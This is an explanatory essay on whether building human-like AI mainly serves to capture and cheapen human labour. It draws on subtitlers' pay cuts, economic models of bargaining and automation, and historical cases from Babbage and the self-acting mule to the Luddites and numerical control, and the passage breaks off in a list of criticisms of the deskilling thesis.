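# Is it justified to build machines that emulate human intelligence? The argument that it mainly captures and cheapens human labour

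## What does the argument claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need their minds for, such as translating, reasoning or programming. Much of the field has judged its machines against human ability, and several companies now openly aim to build machines that can do most of the work people do. Critics from economics, Marxist theory and the humanities object that such machines mainly let their owners take over workers' skills and pay less for them. Defenders answer that machines that can do what human minds do would make people in general better off.

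Translators have already experienced what the critics describe. Agencies used to hire freelancers to translate television subtitles from scratch. Many now have a machine translate them first and hire freelancers to correct the output, which is known as machine translation post-editing. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television from English into Czech, recalls that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. A translator of legal and financial texts reports that per-word rates fell by about half.

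Translation agencies expect post-editors, who correct machine translations, to work much faster, and they set lower rates accordingly. Translators who keep to their old standards say the work is slower, because they have to read the original and the machine's version side by side. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, says it is two or three times harder than ordinary translation. Many experienced translators refuse such jobs, less skilled people take them, and some companies have begun to drop the human check altogether. In the United States, translators' share of all employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Those figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. Translators' relative pay had already begun to slip around 2010, when Google Translate took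 off. Over the same years, translation became cheaper and reached more people than ever.

Critics generalise from cases like this to claim that people build machines to reproduce human thinking chiefly so that the machines' owners can use a skill without paying as much for it as before.

### What it means to emulate human intelligence

The usual starting point is the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in writing, without seeing them, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He predicted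 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing's prediction was out by roughly a quarter of a century. The first machines to pass his test were large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it. Interrogators in three-player games had spotted older models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a randomised, controlled version with newer ones. Interrogators took one model, GPT-4.5, for the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was told to play a character. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues cite this result in *Who are you?* (2026) as their reason for setting a harder task. They gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it pose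 as that researcher to people who knew the researcher well. These people picked the model over a human friend playing the same part in 7 of 10 rounds, but ten rounds are too few to rule out luck.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does". He claimed only that a machine good enough to win the imitation game would have answered the doubters. Winning even requires some concealment, because a machine that did arithmetic instantly and correctly would give itself away. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for half a minute and gives a total that is a hundred too low.

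*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) uses "human-like" for AI that replicates abilities people already have. It avoids "human-level" because the term suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. A 1970s calculator multiplies better than the cleverest human, and a chimpanzee has better short-term memory than we do. So a machine may be far above human level at some tasks without being at all human-like.

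According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), pioneers of AI such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky did not try to stage Turing's game but used it to define their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. More recent definitions often measure the machine by the work it can do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test". As *Pathways to AGI* (2026) explains, an AI passes this test if it does a job and the employer then decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI.

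Other researchers define AGI without reference to the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures a machine against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and disclaims any prediction about automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can displace a worker through cost and scale without matching human cognition, and can match human cognition in areas where there is no labour market. Subtitling is an example of the first case. The agencies didn't need a program that understood Czech as Čermoch does, only a draft good enough that correcting it cost less than starting afresh. So the critics' charge can apply before AGI exists, and it doesn't depend on whether machines think.

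### The argument step by step

*Automation* means that a machine takes over a task that people did. *Augmentation* means that a machine raises what a person can do while the person stays necessary. For example, an employer will pay far more for an hour of a worker's time with a bulldozer than with a shovel. The two can be hard to tell apart. Gonçalves gives the example of the nineteenth-century knitting frame, which multiplied its operator's output and destroyed the livelihoods of several other workers, so whether it counts as augmentation or automation depends on which workers one considers. A post-editor, who corrects machine translations, is also on paper an augmented translator.

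*Bargaining power* is a party's ability to get a larger share of what two sides produce together. Much of it comes from the *outside option*, which is what each side would have without a deal. If a translator turns down $1.50 a minute, their outside option is whatever other clients will pay. An agency that once had nothing to deliver without a translator can now fall back on a machine draft.

The *labour share* is the part of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It can hold steady while a skill gets cheaper. Suppose an agency charges a studio $10 per minute of subtitles and pays the translator $5, so the labour share is half. If the translator's rate drops to $1.50 and the agency's price stays the same, the share falls to 15 per cent and the agency gets the saving. But if competition drives the agency's price down to $3, the translator's $1.50 is still half, and the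 studio gets the saving.

The argument then runs like this:

1. Emulation: developers build AI to match abilities that people have.
2. Capture: the AI draws those abilities from people's work, and somebody else owns the result.
3. Cheapening: this makes those people easier to replace, which lowers their pay and bargaining power.
4. Purpose: that is mainly what the project of emulating human intelligence serves to do.
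5. Wrongness: the project is therefore unjustified.

One can accept any of these claims and still reject the next. For example, a machine can emulate human intelligence without capturing human labour. A chess system from the AI company DeepMind played better than people do, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whom Brynjolfsson quotes, attributed its strength to not having learned from humans.

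Capturing labour need not cheapen it either, or at least not everyone's. Coding assistants were trained largely on programs that people had written. Yet according to the Financial Times, experienced software developers have so far benefited, because the assistants type the code while the developers still decide what to build. Beginners, who used to do much of the typing, have more reason to worry.

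The fact that machines cheapen labour also doesn't show that this is what they are mainly for. The subtitlers' losses are real, but translation software could still be used mainly to let migrants read letters from the tax office, which few of them would ever have hired a translator to do. A critic has to show that saving on labour outweighs the other uses, which is much harder than showing that it happens.

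The argument's last step, from the purpose of the machines to the wrongness of building them, is its weakest. Many firms buy machinery to cut their wage bills, and few people think the combine harvester was a moral mistake. The critic therefore needs a further premise, for instance that nobody may make another person's skill worthless for profit without compensating them. Brynjolfsson accepts that even a fully automated economy could in principle share its proceeds widely, but adds that people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position to insist on it.

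The conclusion could also hold without the claim about purpose. If these machines ruined millions of people, the project might well be unjustified even if its builders had wanted only to understand the mind. Their purpose matters for deciding whether to blame them, and it helps predict what developers are likely to build next.

### What "serves to" can mean

The fourth claim is ambiguous because "serves to" can refer to an intention, a reason for funding or an effect. Suppose a linguist writes a translation program because she wants to know how meaning gets from one language into another. Investors back her because agencies spend heavily on translators and want to reduce the bill. Once the program is on sale, the agencies cut their rates, and many people can read things they could not read before. The linguist did not intend to cheapen translators' work, but investors funded the program because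 it would. Cheapening that work is also one of the program's effects, which one has to weigh against the benefit to readers.

Each sense of the claim needs different evidence. Letters, interviews and internal documents are evidence of intention, though a public mission statement shows only what a company is willing to declare. Budgets and investors' expectations are evidence about funding, and pay and hiring records are evidence about effects. Much of the disagreement over AI and work comes from confusing these senses. For example, a critic shows that wages fell and concludes that somebody planned it, or a defender cites a founder's good intentions as if they showed what happened to wages.

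Turing is a good test of the distinction. He hoped that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which sounds like a threat to anyone who lives by intellectual work. But on Gonçalves's reading, Turing was content to use chess as his testing ground until critics dismissed it as too rule-bound, and he then chose language because they had insisted that no machine could master it. He was concerned with what machines could do, not with labour costs.

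Brynjolfsson describes how people with different motives can back the same machine. Engineers like to copy human abilities because humans show that the task is possible. Managers like the copies because labour is the biggest item in almost every company's budget. The funding sense is therefore probably the most promising for the critic, since it requires only that much of the money would have gone elsewhere if the machines had saved no wages, even if no engineer wishes workers ill.

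### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, holds the moderate economic version. He expects great benefits from human-like AI but thinks that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment workers. He warns of a "Turing trap", in which workers lose bargaining power while wealth and political influence concentrate among those who control the technology, leaving everyone else without the means to change the arrangement. He wants to correct the incentives, including American tax rules that favour income from capital over income from work, but says he does not want to slow the technology down.

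In the Marxist version of the argument, the problem is ownership. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Eye of the Master*, argues that AI has always imitated the organisation of labour, not the brain. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, start from the division between people who own technology and people who work for a wage under the owners' direction, and argue that each group has different things to fear from AI. They see a clue in the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

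The humanist version of the argument is mainly about losses other than money. Kronenberg (2025), in *Are Translators Necessary?*, uses literary translation as a test case for whether we want a society that pushes people aside, de-skills them and demoralises them. This kind of objection would still apply if every displaced translator received a full salary for life.

The view opposed to all of these is that AI benefits people in general. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), writing as head of OpenAI, looks forward to "universal prosperity". He expects that once everyone has powerful and easy-to-use AI, people will find new ways to create value, and new science will improve life for all. He concedes that a few companies could end up holding the power, and that governments may need new economic models for everyone to share in the gains. Someone who holds this view can accept everything the subtitlers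 report about their pay and still deny that such losses are the machines' main effect or a sufficient reason not to build them.

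## How can a machine copy of a skill weaken the people who have it?

The claim that copying a skill cheapens it needs a mechanism, because a machine can also make the worker beside it more productive and better paid. Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" describes one that depends less on how clever the machine is than on which of two parties can manage without the other.

### How the Turing trap closes

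Brynjolfsson distinguishes machines that complement workers by augmenting them from machines that substitute for workers by automating their work. Complements can raise employment as well as pay. Jet engines, for example, let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. Brynjolfsson thinks most technology of the past two centuries complemented workers, and he points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He does not think this record guarantees that the next machines will do the same.

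Historically, most of what a business needs to know has been in its workers' heads. Nobody knows enough to run even a medium-sized firm alone, so firms had to spread the knowledge over many people, each of whom had some bargaining power. Brynjolfsson calls this knowledge inalienable, because nobody can learn everything another person knows and the law does not let people transfer ownership of what is in their heads. A translation agency can buy a week of a translator's time, but it loses her knowledge of Czech if she leaves. Once a program can do what she did, somebody can own that ability, copy it, sell it and keep it after she has gone.

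Brynjolfsson explains why ownership matters using incomplete contracts theory, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from 1986 onwards. No contract covers everything that may come up, and when something is left out, whoever owns the asset that the work cannot do without can hold out for better terms. Brynjolfsson argues that people whose knowledge is indispensable similarly get a higher income and a voice in decisions, and that both can move to a machine's owner when the knowledge moves into the machine. He says this makes it possible, but not inevitable, for power to concentrate. If many firms sold equally good translation software, translators could buy it too, and nobody would own an indispensable asset.

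The last step is political. People who lived on a share of what the machines produced would be trapped, because they could not bargain by withholding their labour if the terms got worse. Brynjolfsson compares them to the losers from free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. In his account, the winners gained power and went back on the deal.

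Retired people look like a counterexample, since many live on public pensions and defend them very well at elections. Brynjolfsson could answer that votes protect people only while wealth cannot buy elections, and he does warn that concentrated economic power tends to produce concentrated political power. But this political forecast is much less certain than the economic argument before it.

Part of Brynjolfsson's essay is out of date, because several of its more reassuring premises depended on what machines could do when it appeared in spring 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A program might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job had twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. He described soothing a baby or picking the ripest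 blueberry as "difficult if not impossible for current machines". He concluded that automating a whole job is usually very hard, and that developers would do better to build tools for doing what no person can do.

But how hard it is to automate a job changes from year to year. His argument that augmentation is worth more has a similar weakness, because it holds only if machines cannot invent new goods themselves. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, automates all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks end up with endless leisure and unlimited clay pots, but nothing like modern health, because most of the value created since then came from new goods.

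The steps about ownership, bargaining and redistribution do not depend on any of these limits, and they become more pressing as machines improve. Better machines also weaken Brynjolfsson's remedy, since a tool can augment only a worker who still contributes something the tool lacks.

### A wage bargain in numbers

Suppose a translator and an agency together produce work worth 100. Without an agreement, she could earn 40 elsewhere and the agency would have nothing to sell, so an agreement creates a gain of 60. Economists often assume that the two sides split such a gain equally, which gives her 70 (her 40 plus half of 60) and the agency 30.

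Now a machine comes on the market that can do the same work at a cost of 70. The agency could buy it and clear 30, so its outside option, or fallback, is now 30. The gain from an agreement shrinks from 60 to 30, and the translator gets 40 plus half of that, which is 55. The agency still prefers to hire her, because 45 is better than 30, so it never buys the machine, but mentioning that it could is enough to lower her pay.

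| Situation | Joint output | Translator's outside option | Agency's fallback | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Machine available at a cost of 70 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Machine available at a cost of 50 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Machine at 50, and other clients pay less | 100 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Tool that still needs the translator | 140 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

The fourth row matters most for the critics' claim about cheapening. If one agency can get the machine, its rivals can too, so the translator's other offers also get worse. The translator's skill then earns less from any client, not just from one.

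The last row shows augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense. The tool raises joint output to 140 but produces nothing without the translator, so the agency's fallback stays at zero and her pay rises to 90. Her share of output still falls from 70 to 64 per cent, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean that workers are worse off.

Once the machine is available, the translator's wage is 55, halfway between the machine's cost of 70 and the 40 she could earn elsewhere. The wage no longer depends on the value of the work. If studios paid twice as much for subtitles, whether a person or a machine made them, the agency would keep the entire increase and she would still get 55. The agency replaces her only when the machine's cost drops below 40.

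The example assumes that the machine's work is as good as hers. If somebody has to correct the machine's draft, the cost of correcting it is part of the cost of the machine, so bad software is not much of a threat to anyone. The example also assumes an equal split. A worker with more bargaining power would start from a higher wage and have more to lose.

### Does the threat alone hold pay down?

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, put the same idea into a model of the American economy. In the model, a firm with an open vacancy learns each quarter what it would cost to automate the job. If the cost is low enough, the firm automates the job and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker and splits the gain equally with the one it finds, as the agency did with the translator. An unfilled vacancy is worth something to the firm because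 it may be able to automate the job later, so it can more easily resist a high wage demand.

The threat tends to grow in booms, when firms have more to gain from automating. Pay then rises more slowly than output per worker, just when workers should be in their strongest position. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018 to explain why unemployment and vacancies swing so widely while wages move so little. When they held the probability of automation constant, the swings in the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, relative to the swings in wages, were 36 per cent smaller. This suggests that the threat could matter a good deal even in years when firms install few machines.

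This model gives a critic only limited support, because it describes how pay moves over booms and slumps and does not show that the threat lowers pay over decades. Threatened workers get smaller rises, but they also find jobs more easily. A firm that can fall back on a machine takes less of a risk when it opens a vacancy, so firms open more of them and unemployment falls. In a version where skilled people operate the machines that compete with unskilled people, the threat holds back only the pay of the unskilled, and the gap between the two groups widens.

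The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the theory. Leduc and Liu compared American industries, using the falling price of computers as a measure of the threat of automation and giving it more weight in industries whose tasks are easier to automate. A 1 per cent rise in the threat went with a clear increase in vacancies, of 0.35 per cent. Pay fell by only about 0.002 per cent in the same quarter, although small effects can build up over time. When they allowed for changes in union membership, the effect on pay was no longer distinguishable from zero. That check also excluded the first fifteen years of wage data, so it is hard to know how much to conclude from it.

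In the unpublished working paper *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, with an index of how easily machines could take over each job. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology. Experience also raises pay less in threatened occupations, as one would expect if employers will not pay much extra for know-how that a machine may soon supply. A sceptic can reply that jobs that are easy to automate are often also easy to send abroad, so some of the effect may come from other pressures.

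The effect was larger where unions were stronger. A union has usually won its members a share of the gain, which a machine can threaten, whereas a worker who earns no more than she could get elsewhere has no such share to lose. But Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found something like the reverse in German manufacturing, where workers at the average firm receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs. A strong union has more to lose from the threat, but it may also be able to stop the firm from carrying it out. Which matters more may well differ between countries.

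### Why average pay might rise anyway

The example of one agency and one translator cannot show what happens to wages across an economy, because the money the agency saves goes elsewhere in that economy. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, conclude that new technology is unlikely to lower everybody's wages. On their assumptions, it raises the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machinery, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the data support that condition. In a 2017 draft, they also require that the technology not reduce competition, and they warn that some groups of workers may lose even though others must gain.

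Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the reasoning back to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital. Labour is the only thing in fixed supply. Because firms compete, the price of one unit of the good, which he set at 1, just covers the cost of making it:

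w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose that a unit of output sells for 1 and takes half an hour of labour and half a unit of capital, which is used up in production. If interest is 10 per cent, the wage must be 0.90 an hour. A new process then takes only 0.2 hours of labour but 0.7 units of capital. At the old wage a unit costs 0.95 to make this way, so firms adopt the process and compete for workers until the extra profit has gone. By then the wage is 1.15, which is 28 per cent higher, even though each unit needs 60 per cent less labour. Savers will supply as much capital as firms want at 10 per cent, but nobody can manufacture more workers, so the whole gain goes to the workers.

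This result depends on the interest rate. If the rush for capital pushed the rate up to 18 per cent, the wage would be 0.87, a little lower than at the start. Simon thought better technology could reduce wages only in this way. Ben Moll, an economist who commented below the Digitopoly post, mentioned a project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which the result no longer holds because capital is harder to get. According to slides on the model in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, workers would then suffer from too little investment, the opposite of what people usually fear about robots.

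The condition about competition may matter more to the critics' argument. Employers in Simon's economy pass on their savings because a rival would otherwise hire their workers away. Brynjolfsson fears that a few companies will own the machines, and companies that don't have to compete for workers have no reason to raise wages. Caselli and Manning's result doesn't cover that case. A rise in average pay also doesn't help subtitlers much if the people who gain are in other trades.

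### If machines could do all the work

A firm in Simon's economy always needs some labour. AGI might remove even that need. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into elementary tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up figures in a spreadsheet ranks low, and walking over uneven ground ranks high. Output needs all the tasks, and plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Over time, machines become able to do higher-ranked tasks. Korinek and Suh assume competitive markets, in which workers earn what an extra hour of work adds to output.

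For a given stock of capital, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Machines do the automated tasks in abundance, which makes the work that still needs people more valuable. But as fewer such tasks remain, more workers crowd into them and their labour stops being scarce. The turning point can come suddenly. In one example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages climb until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85 per cent. In general, with k units of capital per unit of labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do k/(1 + k) of all tasks. With ten units that is ten elevenths, so wages reach their lowest point while one task in eleven still requires a person.

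Capital does not stay fixed, of course. Automation makes investment more profitable, and a larger stock of machines makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulated in several versions:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up.
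- If machines can do everything within twenty years, wages edge up and then collapse before the twenty years are over, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.
- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover in about the ninth year.

If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages in the first scenario peak after about ten years, and labour later stops being scarce. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even though machines could do everything.

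In the main model, a single household represents everyone and owns all the capital, so nobody is poor. When wages collapse, this household gets richer faster than ever. The collapse is a disaster for people who live only on their wages, and their number depends on who owns the machines.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that markets are again competitive. In the long run, a worker's pay cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That value stays above zero because the computing power could be used for something else, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the computers in the economy might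 one day perform 10^54, so even billions of brains would add very little to the total.

Yet Restrepo also proves that wages as a whole never fall below their level before AGI, which seems to directly contradict Korinek and Suh. Restrepo imagines a small group of workers withdrawing to a zone without AGI and producing things in the old way. They would make as much as they used to earn. If AGI had pushed their wages below that, the economy could raise its output by moving them there. But a competitive economy already arranges production to maximize output, so their wages cannot have fallen that far.

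The two results are consistent because they have different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, in which people do everything unaided. Korinek and Suh start from today's wage, which is higher because workers have a large stock of machines that still need them. In their equations, full automation lowers the wage to exactly the level it would have if machines could do nothing. With their parameters, it falls from about 1.4 to 0.5. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore compatible with workers losing nearly two-thirds of their present pay. The guarantee covers workers as a whole, not any particular trade, and Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if output also depends on other finite resources such as land, since the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

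How the transition goes for workers depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If the obstacle is knowing how to write the programs, pay can drop suddenly when a machine can do the last task in someone's trade.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects that physical work may need so much computing power that people keep doing it, which would preserve a positive labour share. This could last forever only if the cost of automating such work were infinite or the supply of computing power were limited, and either would contradict one of Restrepo's premises. The objection is stronger over a few decades, the period that matters to anyone choosing a trade now.

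The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is also consistent with Simon's claim that technology can reduce wages only by driving up the return on capital. With their parameters, the yearly return rises from about 16 per cent to 50 per cent before subtracting wear and tear. Normally a high return attracts investment until it falls again, because each extra machine needs people to work with it and the number of people is limited. If machines need no workers, adding more of them doesn't make each one less productive, so the return stays high and the owners of capital keep the gain. The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore differ mainly on whether people remain necessary for some essential part of production.

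None of these competitive models includes bargaining, and wages do fairly well in Restrepo's. Even so, he points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. A strike would then cost employers only the price of the computing power that replaced the strikers. Restrepo suggests sharing the proceeds either through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land. A universal income would leave people dependent on those who control the machines, the position Brynjolfsson warns about, while public ownership would at least give them a claim on the asset that everyone else needed.

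## Have machines been built to weaken workers before?

Employers found ways to pay less for skill before they had machines that could supply it. In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described what economists now call the Babbage principle. An employer who gives a whole job to one person has to hire someone skilled enough for its hardest part and pay that person's rate for the easy parts too. Splitting the job lets the employer buy only as much of each grade of skill as the work requires.

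Suppose a job takes ten hours. Two of them need an expert at $40 an hour, and anybody could do the other eight at $15 an hour. If the expert does everything, the job costs $400. If the employer splits it, the expert's part costs $80 and the rest costs $120, for a total of $200, although nobody works any faster. Five such jobs used to need five experts, and now one can do the hard parts of all five. The other four have to find work elsewhere that needs their skill, or accept $15 an hour. The people who take over the easy parts may well be better off than before.

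In Babbage's example, ten men, women and children made pins in seven processes, earning between 4½ pence and 6 shillings (72 pence) a day. The labour for a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. Babbage calculated that it would cost 46 pence if the best-paid man did all the work, even if he worked as fast as the others.

Babbage saw that the principle also covered mental work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of these workers knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who did. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace this last group, and Pasquinelli's history of AI starts with that step from divided labour to machine.

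Nothing in this requires an employer to wish workers harm. The historical charge is stronger, since it says that some machines were weapons.

### The machine that was meant to end a strike

The charge that machines are built to weaken workers goes back to Ure, who admired factories. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he wrote that the "constant aim and tendency" of improvements in machinery was to do without human labour or to make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children, or trained artisans with ordinary labourers. He complained that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he became. Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), treated Ure's book as an admission, and thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts. He also quoted James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam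 hammer, who told a royal commission that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 his new machine tools had let him cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and greatly increase his profits.

Ure is an unreliable source on what inventors wanted. In the same book he says that such improvements always have a philanthropic aim, because they spare workers exhausting effort. He was defending the factory owners, and it suited him to warn workers that strikes would only bring the machines sooner. The self-acting mule, which both men used as their main example, is a better test.

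A spinning mule drew out and twisted hundreds of cotton threads at once. On the older version, a skilled man had to control the return of the heavy carriage and the winding of the thread. These spinners were well organised, and in 1824 Parliament made unions legal. When the spinners struck, the mill owners turned to Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer. According to Grace's Guide, an online reference work on British industrial history, they had to call on him three times, and he told them he knew nothing about cotton spinning. He patented a mule that did the spinner's part by itself in 1825, and a much better one in 1830.

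The mill owners' motive for seeking the self-acting mule is about as clear as historical motives get. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, find that spinners' wages had not been rising before the invention, so the owners seem to have been reacting to the strike rather than to rising wages. The historian Kristine Bruland, in a 1982 article, studied three textile machines, including the mule, and concluded that employers had sought all three to break the hold of organised workers.

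Three machines could be exceptions, so Aurich and Dittmar collected more than 500 reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with English patents in 21 industries. After unions became legal, each extra report of a textile strike was associated with about 4 per cent more textile patents in the same year. The link held after they controlled for wages and output in each industry, and patents did not predict strikes the following year. The link was about twice as strong for patents of above-average quality as for the rest, but it disappeared among the top 5 per cent. Strikes apparently encouraged good improvements more than breakthroughs. Newspaper reports are a rough measure of conflict, and something unrecorded could have caused both the strikes and the patents, but the pattern fits Bruland's account.

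Ure expected the self-acting mule to get rid of most of the male spinners, and he cited a mill owner near Stockport who reckoned on saving £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty of them. The pay of men who stayed on the old hand mules did fall. But William Lazonick, an economic historian, showed in 1979 that adult men in Lancashire largely kept control of the new machines. Somebody still had to fix the mule when it went wrong and oversee the piecers, the assistants who joined broken threads. The mills left this to men called minders, who recruited their own piecers and paid them out of their own earnings. Some owners tried and failed to abolish this arrangement. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) reports hourly earnings from the 1890s which imply that a minder in Oldham made about twice as much as his senior piecer.

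The minders did well partly because their piecers did badly, so their success was hardly a gain for workers in general. The inventors did not get rich either. According to Grace's Guide, the improved mule cost £12,000 to develop and had earned back only £7,000 by 1839.

Spinners in New England were less fortunate. In 1902 T. M. Young, an English visitor to American mills, published a superintendent's account of his mule spinners, whom the superintendent thought a tough crowd. One Saturday, after the men had gone home, the managers smashed a roomful of mules with sledgehammers, replaced them with ring frames, a rival type of spinning machine, and hired girls to run them. Ring spinning was cheaper in Lancashire too, so the men fared differently there in good part because of the strength of their union and how mills in each country organised supervision.

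### What the Luddites demanded

The Luddites, whose name is now used for people who hate technology, broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. Most of the stocking knitters who began the movement in Nottinghamshire worked on a machine themselves, the stocking frame, which was more than two hundred years old. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that were cut from a sheet of fabric and soon fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the agreed terms.

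In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. The croppers, highly paid men who finished woollen cloth by raising and shearing its surface, wanted to stop the use of gig mills and shearing frames, which did that work. An old statute prohibited gig mills, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. The croppers' case is closer to that of today's translators than the knitters' is, because a machine could do what the croppers had spent years learning, and no agreed rate of pay would have protected them for long.

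Workers seldom broke machines as a first resort. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes it as one of several tactics, including petitions, unions and strikes, that workers used when employers broke with custom and the state did not intervene. The knitters also lobbied for a law to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

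Other workers have found that a new technology improved their position. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo studied the arrival of electricity in Sweden in the early twentieth century, when power lines from hydroelectric plants reached some parishes sooner than similar ones. Strikes became more common where electricity came first. Most were for better terms, in sectors that were looking for more workers. In their article for The Conversation, *Sweden's first labour movement didn't fear technological change*, they say they found no strike against electrification itself.

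### Numerical control and the deskilling thesis

The best-known modern case against the machine builders concerns metalworking. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool. In record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which it then replayed to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer worked from drawings and wrote out the movements as numbers, so the instructions came from an office instead of the shop floor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control from 1949, largely with money from the US Air Force, and it became the industry standard.

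Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that technical merit alone does not explain why numerical control beat record-playback. Record-playback worked, cost less and suited the small shops that did most of the country's metalworking. In his account, managers preferred numerical control because they expected it to take decisions away from machinists, many of them union members. The engineers liked its mathematical elegance, and the Air Force could afford it. Noble wanted to show that technology reflects the relations between the people who pay for it and the people who work with it.

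His evidence that managers wanted control is good, since many of them said so in print. It is harder to show that they would have chosen record-playback without that motive. A recording can reproduce only what somebody has already cut by hand, and the Air Force wanted wings and engine parts with curved surfaces that even excellent machinists could hardly make. Record-playback also did not protect machinists as a class, because it turned one machinist's skill into a tape that the company owned and could run without the machinist. But machinists still made the tapes, which they did not do under numerical control.

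Noble also found that the plan often went wrong. Programs contained errors, metal varied and tools wore out, so managers who had put untrained people on the machines got scrap and had to rely on experienced machinists after all. Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith later compared American industries that adopted computerised machine tools to different extents from the 1970s onward. Total employment rose in industries that adopted more of the tools, but less educated workers lost jobs while college graduates gained them. Unionised workers did comparatively well.

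Noble extended an argument that Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman considered the Babbage principle central to modern management. In his view, managers under capitalism collect the knowledge of a craft, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers to carry out simple steps, which makes each worker cheaper and easier to replace. He thought the same was happening in offices, where clerks did fragments of the work a bookkeeper had once done from start to finish.

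The main criticisms of the deskilling thesis are these:

- Braverman says little about resistance. The Lancashire minders kept their position through union strength and through their employers' need for supervisors.
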